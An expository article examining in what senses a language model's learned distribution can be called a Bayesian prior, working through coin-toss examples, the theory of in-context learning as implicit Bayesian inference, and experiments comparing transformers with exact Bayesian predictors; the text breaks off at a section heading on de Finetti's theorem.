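# Can a language model's learned distribution be described as a Bayesian prior?

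## What is a Bayesian prior, and what does a language model learn?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over a set of hypotheses before some specified evidence is taken into account. Bayes' rule gives the distribution that should replace the prior once the evidence is known. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large corpus of writing by adjusting it to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. Researchers often say that the trained model has a "prior" and that a prompt or further training "updates" it. This usage is sometimes exact and sometimes loose, and "prior" can refer to at least four different things.

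### Seven heads in ten tosses

For example, a coin may have an unknown probability θ of landing heads. θ is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly but it explains the observed tosses. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. Someone with no reason to favour any of them can start from a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the interval.

The coin now lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, which for this particular run of tosses is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. A fair coin gives the run a probability of about 0.0010 and a coin with θ = 0.7 gives it about 0.0022, so the tosses favour 0.7 over fairness by a factor of roughly 2.3 (which is far from ruling fairness out). Bayes' rule makes this comparison for every value of θ at once:

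p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after the evidence. The denominator only rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior is 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, a Beta(8, 4) distribution. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conjugate priors* (2022) uses the same rule to update a uniform prior to Beta(9, 5) after 8 heads and 4 tails.

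If θ were known, the probability that the next toss lands heads would be θ. Since it is unknown, the Bayesian forecast is the average of θ over the posterior, called the posterior predictive. For a Beta(α, β) prior and y heads in n tosses, EURECOM's *Coin toss* derives it as (α + y)/(α + β + n). With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the forecast is 8/12, or about 0.67. This is lower than the observed frequency of 0.7 because a uniform prior has the same effect as one head and one tail seen in advance. A more concentrated prior has more influence on the forecast. Someone who has handled many coins and found nearly all of them fair might start from Beta(50, 50), and the same ten tosses would then give a forecast of 57/110, or about 0.52.

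Two priors can give the same first forecast but different forecasts after the same data, so the first forecast alone does not identify the prior. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) both give heads a probability of 0.7 on the first toss of a coin. After ten tails in a row, that probability falls to 0.35 under the first prior but only to 0.69 under the second.

### From a corpus to a learned distribution

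Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The division can be finer than a reader would expect: most tokenisers treat "17" with a space before it and "17" without one as two separate tokens, as Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, notes. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule:

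p(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ p(xₜ | x before t)

A language model's learned distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to token sequences after training. By the chain rule, the probability of a three-token sequence is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). The chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so using it does not imply that a model has hypotheses about the world or a prior over them.

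Training minimises the cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token that got probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one that got 0.01. Suppose "heads" follows a certain phrase in 70% of cases and "tails" in the rest. A constant forecast of 0.7 for heads then has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. A forecast of 0.99 averages about 1.39, because it incurs a large loss whenever "tails" follows. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) classes this stage as distribution estimation, in which a perfect result would reproduce the distribution that generated the text.

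A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent, usually in two ways. Fine-tuning on examples keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the general corpus with selected, helpful responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Wagner and Abend point out that each score rates a single response rather than a distribution, so the way to maximise the score is to put all the probability on the best response. Developers normally limit this concentration by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution.

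In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions caused by examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. When the prompt contained the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, though nobody had trained it on the task of matching people to nationalities.

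When software samples text from a language model, it divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. How often a chatbot gives each answer can therefore depend on the temperature setting as well as the model.

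### Four things people call "the model's prior"

The earliest is the inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some functions rather than others. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "prior" this way in *Better priors as a safety problem*, where he argues that a network fitted naively to data has the "wrong" prior because its bias towards simple functions may not match human judgements of what is plausible. The hypotheses here are the functions the network could learn, and the evidence is the entire training set.

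Most machine-learning papers that refer to a language model's prior mean the distribution over text that the model has learned. This distribution exists only after training on the corpus, and it is "prior" in the sense that it comes before the prompt.

Others mean the probabilities that a model gives to propositions about the world, such as that a certain coin is fair or that a patient has a certain disease. These would be the model's credences, if it has any. Finally, "prior" can mean the kinds of author, character or conduct that the model is likely to produce before a conversation narrows them down. Such a character or type of author is called a persona.

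| What "the model's prior" refers to | Distribution over | Held before |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | functions the network could compute | the training data |
| Learned distribution | sequences of tokens | the prompt |
| Probabilities about the world | propositions | whatever evidence the prompt reports |
| Range of behaviour | personas or courses of action | the conversation so far |

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open-weight models 50 variants of a phrase like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", then rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to 1. Every model gave heads the higher probability. When the prompt first stated how often the coin landed heads, the models without instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses) generally still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%,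 whatever the stated figure.

These models have a prior in favour of heads if "prior" means the learned distribution, because "heads" is the more probable continuation after those words. Gupta and colleagues also speak of a prior over θ, the coin's bias. But at this stage they measured only an opening forecast, which does not determine a prior over θ. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300), for example, are different priors that give the same opening forecast. The forecast also does not show that the model represents θ at all.

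The inductive bias determined how the network would generalise from whatever text it got. It is separate from the lean towards heads, which the network learned from its corpus. The same architecture, trained by the same method on a corpus in which every coin lands tails, would presumably favour "tails".

The lean toward "heads" also doesn't mean that real coins favour heads. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to separate three quantities that all look like "the probability of heads". The first is how often writers put "heads" after such a phrase. The second is the probability that a good guesser will answer "heads", which is 1 for any coin biased toward heads, since always naming the likelier side gives the most correct guesses. The third is the chance that the coin lands heads. The frequency in text matches this chance only if the corpus consists of faithful reports of tosses, and ordinary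 writing is not made up of such reports.

Experiments confirm that a model's draws and its judgements can differ. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, generated runs of 100 simulated tosses and asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant model from Meta, whether each run came from a coin with a given bias. The model reliably rejected wrong biases. They then had the model produce the tosses itself and applied the same test to those runs. Accuracy on the correct bias fell sharply for every coin except the always-heads and always-tails coins. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random coin flip 200 times and got heads 85% of the time. In a separate test on other distributions, GPT-4o could describe a target almost perfectly but failed to draw from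 it. The accurate descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts stated the target and GPT-4o had to do little more than repeat it.

Models from more than one company fail in this way. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 independent requests for each distribution, and 10 of the models failed on all 15. If we treated answer frequencies as a model's beliefs about coins or dice, we would have to attribute absurd beliefs to nearly all of these models. A simpler interpretation is that answer frequencies are poor evidence of beliefs. The probabilities a model states aren't necessarily better evidence, since they are also text.

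The same prompt leaves open who is speaking. If the learned distribution gives heads a probability of 0.7, every author the model can imitate might write "heads" 70% of the time. Alternatively, half the probability might lie on writers of statistics exercises, who write "heads" 50% of the time, and half on storytellers, who write it 90% of the time. The next-word probability is the same in both cases, but longer texts can reveal the difference. If each author's tosses are independent, two heads in a row have a probability of 0.49 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, because a first "heads" makes it more likely that the author is a storyteller.

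A model's range of behaviour can also be far narrower than the range it can describe. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from American opinion surveys as personas with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party. They repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, and in 57% of the combinations the answer never changed. They also asked the model, in a single call and with no persona, to estimate how the public's answers were distributed. They compared both methods with the real survey results by total variation distance, the share of probability that sits on the wrong answers. The distance was 0.46 for the pooled persona answers and 0.22 for the direct estimate. The survey results were not in the prompt, so the direct estimate could not have scored better by copying them. Calling the model's prior over opinions broad would therefore be roughly right for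 its description of the public but wrong for its behaviour when it plays one member of the public.

### Prior to what?

A distribution is a prior only relative to the data that will update it. If the ten coin tosses come in two batches, the first with 4 heads and 1 tail and the second with 3 heads and 2 tails, the first batch turns the uniform prior into Beta(5, 2). That posterior is then the prior for the second batch, which turns it into Beta(8, 4), the same result as updating on all ten tosses at once. Similarly, in an MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) lecture on medical trials, a Beta(5, 5) prior becomes Beta(25, 10) after 20 successes and 5 failures, and that posterior can serve as the prior for the next patient.

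A language model's learned distribution also has two roles. It is the result of evidence from the training corpus, perhaps trillions of tokens, and the starting point when the model receives a prompt. It is therefore consistent to say that a model learned its prior, as long as we specify which evidence came before that prior and which comes after. The comparison with the coin assumes that training on a corpus resembles an update by Bayes' rule, which needs a separate argument.

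Post-training can add to the confusion about what "prior" means. Ansari uses "model prior" for a model's unadjusted output probabilities at temperature 1, whether the model is base or instruction-tuned. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability. The tuned version, with the start of its reply already supplied, gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, at 0.178, while its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform than the base model's. A statement about "gemma's prior" over integers can therefore be true of one version and false of the other. Ansari also measured a distribution over answers, which would be a Bayesian forecast only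 if it came from hypotheses whose weights are updated on evidence by Bayes' rule.

Whether that condition holds is the central question for three of the four uses of the word. The fourth, inductive bias, concerns training before any text has come in and raises separate problems. For the learned distribution, the question is whether the probabilities of continuations change with the prompt as they would if the model were weighing hypotheses about the source of the text. For propositions about the world, it is whether any of the model's outputs change with evidence as credences should. For personas, it is whether a conversation or a round of post-training shifts the weights among characters as Bayes' rule would, or changes the characters themselves. In each case, the Bayesian description might be a theorem about idealised training, a testable claim about actual models or only a figure of speech,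 and the answer for one use may not hold for the others.

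## Why would predicting the next token produce a prior?

The true conditional distribution of the next token, given the tokens before it, achieves the lowest possible expected log loss. If each document comes from a hidden source that varies between documents, this distribution is a posterior predictive. The hypotheses are the possible sources of the document, the prior is how common each source is in the corpus, and the evidence is the text so far. Training on such a corpus therefore pushes a network to predict as if it had a prior over sources, even though it receives only tokens.

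### A corpus from two coins

Suppose a corpus contains nothing but records of coin tosses. Half the documents come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. Each document uses one coin throughout and does not name it. Someone who knows all this gives each coin a probability of 1/2 before reading a document. If the first toss is heads, its likelihood is 0.8 under one coin and 0.2 under the other, so the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8. The forecast for the second toss averages the two coins' forecasts with these weights:

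0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A program that has no concept of a coin can find the same number by counting. Among 1,000 documents, about 500 begin with heads, 400 of them from the 0.8 coin and 100 from the 0.2 coin. A second head follows in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100. That makes 340 out of 500, or 0.68.

Longer prefixes work the same way. Two heads favour the 0.8 coin by 16 to 1 and raise the forecast to 0.76, while a head and a tail cancel out and return it to 0.5. Seven heads in ten tosses give a forecast of 0.80, compared with 0.67 under a uniform prior, because the corpus contains no coin with a bias of 0.7 and the tosses favour 0.8 over 0.2 by 256 to 1.

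Log loss rewards this forecast above every other. Write P for the true distribution of the next token after some prefix, and Q for a model's forecast. Then

expected loss of Q = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ Q)

The entropy is the loss that remains even with a perfect forecast. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from forecasting with Q when the outcomes follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A forecast of 0.68 after one head has an expected loss of 0.904 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A model that assumed the coin was the 0.8 one would forecast 0.8 and have an expected loss of 0.962 bits. Ignoring the less likely coin therefore adds 0.058 bits to its expected loss at that position.

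For any mixture of sources, the true conditional distribution splits up in the same way as it does for the coins:

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(next | θ, prefix) × p(θ | prefix)

Here θ ranges over the possible sources, and p(θ | prefix) is the posterior probability of each. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a short proof that holds for every architecture because it only concerns which function has the lowest loss. The proof doesn't show whether a particular network can compute that function or whether training can find it. They specify that the posterior is over hypotheses about the sequence in the prompt, not over the network's weights.

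The theorem implies little about a model's internal workings. The counting program's table has an entry for each prefix and nothing that represents a coin, yet with enough documents its forecasts match the Bayesian ones. So correct forecasts alone can't show that a network represents the sources or calculates a posterior over them.

### Latent concepts and chosen priors

In 2021, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to in-context learning. They proposed that a model learns to infer a latent concept behind each document because the concept helps it predict later sentences. For instance, a short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A list of people and their nationalities, like the prompt that GPT-3 completed, is evidence for the same concept.

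In the formal version, a concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and runs its HMM. Prompts don't look like these documents. Few biographies go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most probable answer still converges to the best possible one as examples accumulate, if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the joins can give against it.

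The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt is one of the pretraining concepts. It also assumes that the token separating the examples isn't much more likely under one concept than under another. Every hidden state must have some chance of following every other under the prompt's concept, so that no prompt is strictly impossible. The most demanding assumption is that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly. The theorem is about that distribution, so it applies to an actual network only as far as the network matches it.

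To see what trained networks do, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from five equally common concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with the length of each example. In-context learning failed when they trained on only one concept. It also failed when they trained on random transitions between tokens, so variety in the data was not enough. It failed again when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. A Bayesian predictor would do roughly the same, since a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

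On GINC, a lower loss also did not always mean better use of a prompt. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) had a validation loss of 1.33 and completed 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but completed 96% correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, because expected loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs in training. A model can therefore make large errors on rare prefixes, such as prompts full of unnatural joins, with little effect on its expected loss.

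In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), Samuel Müller and colleagues chose a prior themselves and trained networks on data sampled from it. Feder and Urbanke, in *Learning Source Structure* (2026), describe the network as learning the map from observed data to the posterior predictive distribution. Most of the computation for inference happens during training, and the network can make predictions for a new dataset without further changes to its weights.

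Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, extended this method to ordinary writing. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of artificial "languages", using a new small, randomly generated program to produce each sequence. They then fixed the model's weights and tested it on Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss began at 8 bits per byte, the value for guessing uniformly among all possible bytes, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. The prior gave every finite sequence of bytes some probability, so it did not rule out real languages.

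The prior was not fully independent of real language, though, because the researchers chose the training settings based on how well the model transferred to natural text. Computing an exact posterior predictive isn't feasible, because it would require averaging over every program that the generator could produce. The falling loss shows that a model can learn a language in context after training on a chosen prior, but it doesn't show how closely the model's forecasts follow Bayes' rule.

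### How close do transformers come to the exact answer?

Smaller experiments can measure how far a trained model's predictions are from Bayesian ones. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences from fully specified sources. They drew new parameters for every sequence, so training could teach only what the sequences had in common. They compared each transformer with "informed Bayes", a predictor that is given the source family and the prior over its parameters, but not the parameters of the sequence at hand. The sources were coins and Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities.

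| Source | Common to all sequences | New in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | the prior over the bias | the bias |
| Pairs, known code | the code by which each token stands for a pair of symbols | the transition tables of the pair's two parts |
| Pairs, hidden code | the fact that tokens stand for pairs | the code and both transition tables |
| Uniform base | the absence of any tokens that are favoured throughout | the transition table |
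| Shared base | the fact that some tokens are favoured throughout | which tokens these are, and the transition table |
| Pooled | the three families that use 64 tokens | the family and its parameters |

Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, as in the corpus above, and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tested both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the two corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. Each figure has a standard error of 0.015. The first transformer therefore gained almost exactly as much from its training as a Bayesian predictor would gain from knowing the right prior.

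A prior also determines which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose a predictor's prior allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, but the coin is fair. After 53 heads and 47 tails, the evidence favours 0.8 over 0.2 by 4,096 to 1, so the predictor forecasts heads with probability 0.80. With a uniform prior, it would forecast 0.53. More tosses do not fix the error, because the forecast keeps swinging between values near 0.2 and 0.8. In the long run, the predictor's average log loss is about 0.32 bits per toss higher than if it always forecast 0.5.

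Feder and Urbanke ran a similar test with the pairs. They trained a transformer on sequences with a known code and then scrambled the token labels in the test sequences. Informed Bayes can only fit sources in which the two parts of each pair vary independently, and they no longer do when the scrambled tokens are decoded with the old code. For one setting, they calculated that the loss of informed Bayes would stay about 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 2.299 bits for informed Bayes and 2.309 for the transformer. This match is better evidence than agreement on familiar data, where any good predictor would do well. A program that only counted which token followed which would eventually have learned the scrambled source.

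The transformer was also slow to adapt to a change of source, as its training family implies, because every training source had stayed constant for the whole sequence. When the researchers replaced the transition tables of both parts midway through a test sequence, informed Bayes kept treating the old tokens as evidence about the new source, and the transformer's loss followed the same gradual decline. Changing both parts should add twice as much loss as changing one, which predicts an extra loss of 0.345 bits after 1,024 tokens. The transformer's was 0.350. The doubling is a weak test on its own, since any predictor that handles the two parts separately and in the same way would pass it.

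Another test measured forecasts made just after a token's first appearance, before the sequence shows what follows it. With a shared base, the successors of other tokens help predict what comes next, and in one setting the transformer's forecast beat a uniform one by 0.793 bits. With a uniform base, those successors don't help, and a different transformer trained on that source gained less than 0.0005 bits. Each transformer had learned whether evidence from elsewhere in the sequence was relevant.

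Learning hidden structure took larger models with more training. When the code changed with every sequence, informed Bayes had to average over 259,459,200 codes. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 of informed Bayes. Depth and training changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

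In earlier experiments, Agarwal and colleagues focused on ruling out memorisation. They used tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", in which the exact posterior is known at each step and there are far too many hypotheses for a network to store. In one task, each sequence used a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so any given mapping in the test set was almost certainly new to the network. The network received pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. The Bayesian answer spreads probability evenly over the outputs not yet used. After four pairs, 16 outputs remain, so the prediction should have an entropy of 4 bits. After 16 pairs, 4 remain and the entropy should be 2 bits.

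A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the distributions themselves. For new inputs, the transformer misplaced about 2.7% of the probability, which is still close but less impressive than the entropy figure suggests.

The paper's hidden Markov model (HMM) task required the network to track which of five hidden states a process was in. The prompt began with the transition and emission probabilities, so the network had to infer the current state but not the rules of the process. At the sequence length used in training, a transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. (The paper's headline figure, 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits, lies between the results for the two tasks.) The transformer's error on the HMM task grew to 0.029 bits on sequences two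 and a half times as long.

Agarwal and colleagues gave the same tasks to other architectures of broadly similar size. Transformers use attention, which lets each position draw on any earlier position according to its content. Mamba, a more recent recurrent design, has no attention, but what it keeps in memory depends on the input. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) received the whole prefix at once and had neither attention nor memory.

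| Average entropy error, in bits | Mapping task | HMM task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The MLP failed at both tasks, so the tasks aren't trivial and having many parameters isn't enough to solve them. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, succeeded at both and beat the transformer on the HMMs, so the results don't show that attention is necessary. Small differences in this table may not reflect differences between the architectures. The transformer in this comparison had about as many parameters as the one that reached an error of 0.000075 bits on the HMM task, but its error was more than 600 times larger because the researchers had not optimised it for that task.

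### Finite data, capacity and optimisation

The theorem concerns expected loss over an unlimited supply of new documents. A real corpus is finite, and the forecast that minimises loss on it can be very poor for new documents. Among 1,000 documents from the two coins, nearly every prefix of 30 tosses occurs only once. A lookup table could record what followed each prefix and forecast it with certainty. It would have almost no loss on tosses after the 30th in the corpus, but its loss would be infinite as soon as a new document shared a prefix with an old one and continued differently. If a network makes sensible forecasts for such prefixes, the reason must be its inductive bias, limits on its size or the way its developers train it.

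These influences can also change which prior a model appears to have. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of numerical examples. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them plus random noise, with the hidden weights defining the task. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution and used only those in training, though with new inputs and noise in every sequence. They trained with squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution rather than the whole distribution.

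A Bayesian predictor whose prior spreads probability evenly over the training tasks, and excludes all others, has the lowest possible expected training loss. A second Bayesian predictor uses the full normal distribution as its prior over tasks, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It does slightly worse than the first on the training tasks and much better on new ones.

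With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the predictor restricted to those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to depart from that predictor. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data per task brought the transformer closer to the restricted predictor, as the theorem would suggest. Above the threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally, even though the restricted predictor would have had a lower training loss.

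Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is true relative to a prior over the training tasks. Relative to a prior over all tasks, the same transformer is close to the Bayesian optimum. It behaved as if its prior were the distribution from which the researchers drew the training tasks, although it was trained on only a finite sample of them. Whether the model is Bayesian here therefore depends on which prior is meant.

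Insufficient training is not a satisfying explanation, because the threshold didn't move when the researchers trained smaller transformers for four times as long. The transformer also hadn't simply blurred the training tasks together. It outperformed a version of the restricted predictor that replaced each task with a cloud of similar tasks, even when the researchers chose the best width for the clouds. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in the smaller models, which suggests that inductive bias plays a part. Training may settle on ridge regression, despite its slightly higher loss, because it is one compact calculation, while the restricted predictor requires storing tens of thousands of tasks.

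Feder and Urbanke treat the untrained architecture as a prior over predictors and the whole training set as evidence. In their framework, training must find the Bayesian predictor, and how hard this is depends on that predictor's complexity under the architecture. The prior over sources that a trained network appears to have would then depend on both the corpus and the inductive bias.

Sometimes training does not find the Bayesian predictor. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, gave a transformer mappings of 16 symbols. Half were rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around after 15, and half were arbitrary one-to-one mappings. If the first two pairs fit the same rotation, the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.94, because an arbitrary mapping would agree with the rotation on the second pair only 1 time in 15. A third matching pair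 raises it to 0.995. Bayes' rule therefore favours the narrower class without a separate preference for simplicity.

When the symbols were ordinary integers, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the integers with arbitrary symbols that changed in every sequence, and gave their order at the start of the prompt. The symbols' names don't affect the Bayesian answer, but the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a model 112 times larger still failed. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The transformer also handled changing symbols when the narrower class required no arithmetic, as with mappings that return every symbol to itself when applied twice. The theorem defines an optimal predictor in all these cases, but whether training came close to it depended on how hard the calculation was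 to learn.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, divides a network's log loss above the optimum into a part due to information lost in the internal representation of the prefix and a part due to errors the output stage makes with the remaining information. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, examine the output stage and find that some forecasts are inherently harder to learn. They call a context ambiguous when many different tokens could plausibly come next.

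They analysed the simplest case, in which k tokens are equally likely to follow. The number of such contexts that the output layer can store is proportional to 1/k. The internal representation also needs more dimensions as k grows. Late in training, the remaining error is roughly proportional to k when k is small compared with the vocabulary. Chance adds further error because each occurrence of a context in the corpus shows only one continuation, so the training signal is noisy unless only one is possible.

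Zucchet and colleagues tested this on text they generated from a known distribution. Each word depended only on the previous two, with frequencies taken from a collection of children's stories. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were further from the true distribution when the context was more ambiguous. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that never followed a given context.

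Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so the researchers used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, as a substitute and compared the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions with them. The smaller model again did worse on ambiguous contexts. This evidence is weaker because the larger model also makes errors and may well share some of them with the smaller one. Rare contexts could also be easy to predict when the model could continue the text by copying from earlier in the sequence.

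The finding matters for reading a prior off a model's probabilities, because the forecasts that depend most on the prior may be the ones networks learn least accurately. A Bayesian forecast depends most on the prior when there is little evidence, and it is then often spread over many possibilities. However, a forecast can also be ambiguous when there is no uncertainty about the source, as with the next roll of a die known to be fair.

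### From specified sources to web text

In all the tests with an exact Bayesian answer, the researchers wrote the program that generated the data. They chose the hypotheses and the prior, so they could calculate the correct forecast. Web text doesn't come with a list of possible sources. The source of a news report might be its author, the newspaper, the agency whose copy the newspaper reprinted or the event itself. Each choice of source gives different hypotheses and a different prior.

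This problem does not affect the step about log loss. Whatever process produced the text, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss. The step about mixtures is less informative unless the sources are specified. One could even treat the whole process behind the web as a single source, which gives a prior with only one hypothesis and a posterior that never changes. The equation would still be correct, but it would not imply that a prompt changes the weights of any interesting hypotheses, such as those about who is writing or whether a claim is true.

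Web documents are not independent draws from a stable population. Writers copy, quote and answer one another, and the mix of writers and topics changes over time. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayes to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class, because there is then no informed Bayesian predictor to imitate. Zucchet and colleagues point out that, past the first few tokens, any exact context appears at most a handful of times in a natural corpus. The model therefore has to rely on similar contexts, and its inductive bias affects which contexts it treats as similar. The regression experiments show that this can produce forecasts that fit a different prior from the one that minimises training loss.

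Feder and Urbanke's transformers were also much smaller than large language models, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 tokens, and their sources had simple, known rules. A larger network might come closer to the Bayesian answer, as the eight-layer models did when the code was hidden, or it might learn a predictor that no one has thought to compare it with. Success on small sources shows that transformers can learn to predict as a Bayesian would. This makes the same result more plausible for language models, but it doesn't establish how far a model trained on the web has done so.

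Feder and Urbanke draw some predictions for language models from their results. A model should keep incurring extra prediction loss on text from outside its training family, however long the prompt is, and it should adapt to a change in the middle of a document as slowly as a predictor that assumes there are no changes. Both predictions could prove false, but testing them precisely would require a description of the training family, and web text has none. Researchers who study general-purpose models have therefore looked for conditions they can check without such a description, such as that the order of examples should not affect a forecast when the order carries no information.

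## When does calling a model Bayesian say something that could be false?

Every possible language model is Bayesian about some set of hypotheses, so the bare claim that a model is Bayesian can't be false. The claim becomes testable once someone names the hypotheses. For example, if the hypotheses are the possible biases of a coin, the order of past tosses should not affect the model's forecast.

### Every text predictor obeys Bayes' rule

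Suppose a program commits the gambler's fallacy and expects tails more strongly the more heads it has seen. After h heads and t tails, it gives heads a probability of (t + 1)/(h + t + 2). A uniform prior would give that probability to tails, so if the coin is biased, the program's forecasts move toward the opposite bias.

The program is still Bayesian in a weak sense. For two tosses, it assigns probability 1/6 each to HH and TT, and 1/3 each to HT and TH. We can treat each string as a hypothesis about the full record and use these four probabilities as the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is 1 if the tosses so far match its string and 0 if they don't. After one head, Bayes' rule eliminates TH and TT and rescales the rest, which leaves HH with a posterior probability of 1/3 and HT with 2/3. The posterior predictive probability of a second head is therefore 1/3, the same as the program's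 forecast.

Any distribution over strings can be described as a Bayesian prior. For a language model, the hypotheses are complete texts, the prior is the learned distribution and the evidence is the prompt. Updating on the prompt means discarding every text that doesn't begin with it. A network with random weights fits this description as well as a trained one does, because the description only requires next-token probabilities that add up to 1.

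The weak version also doesn't constrain how a model treats the same evidence in two different prompts. No text begins with both "heads, heads, tails" and "tails, heads, heads", so a model could forecast heads with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other and still be a mixture over fixed strings.

Calling a model Bayesian rules something out only if the hypotheses spread their probability over many texts in a definite way. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, every sequence of h heads and t tails has probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, whatever the order. A predictor whose only hypotheses are such coins must therefore give HHT, HTH and THH the same probability.

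### De Finetti's theorem and the martingale property

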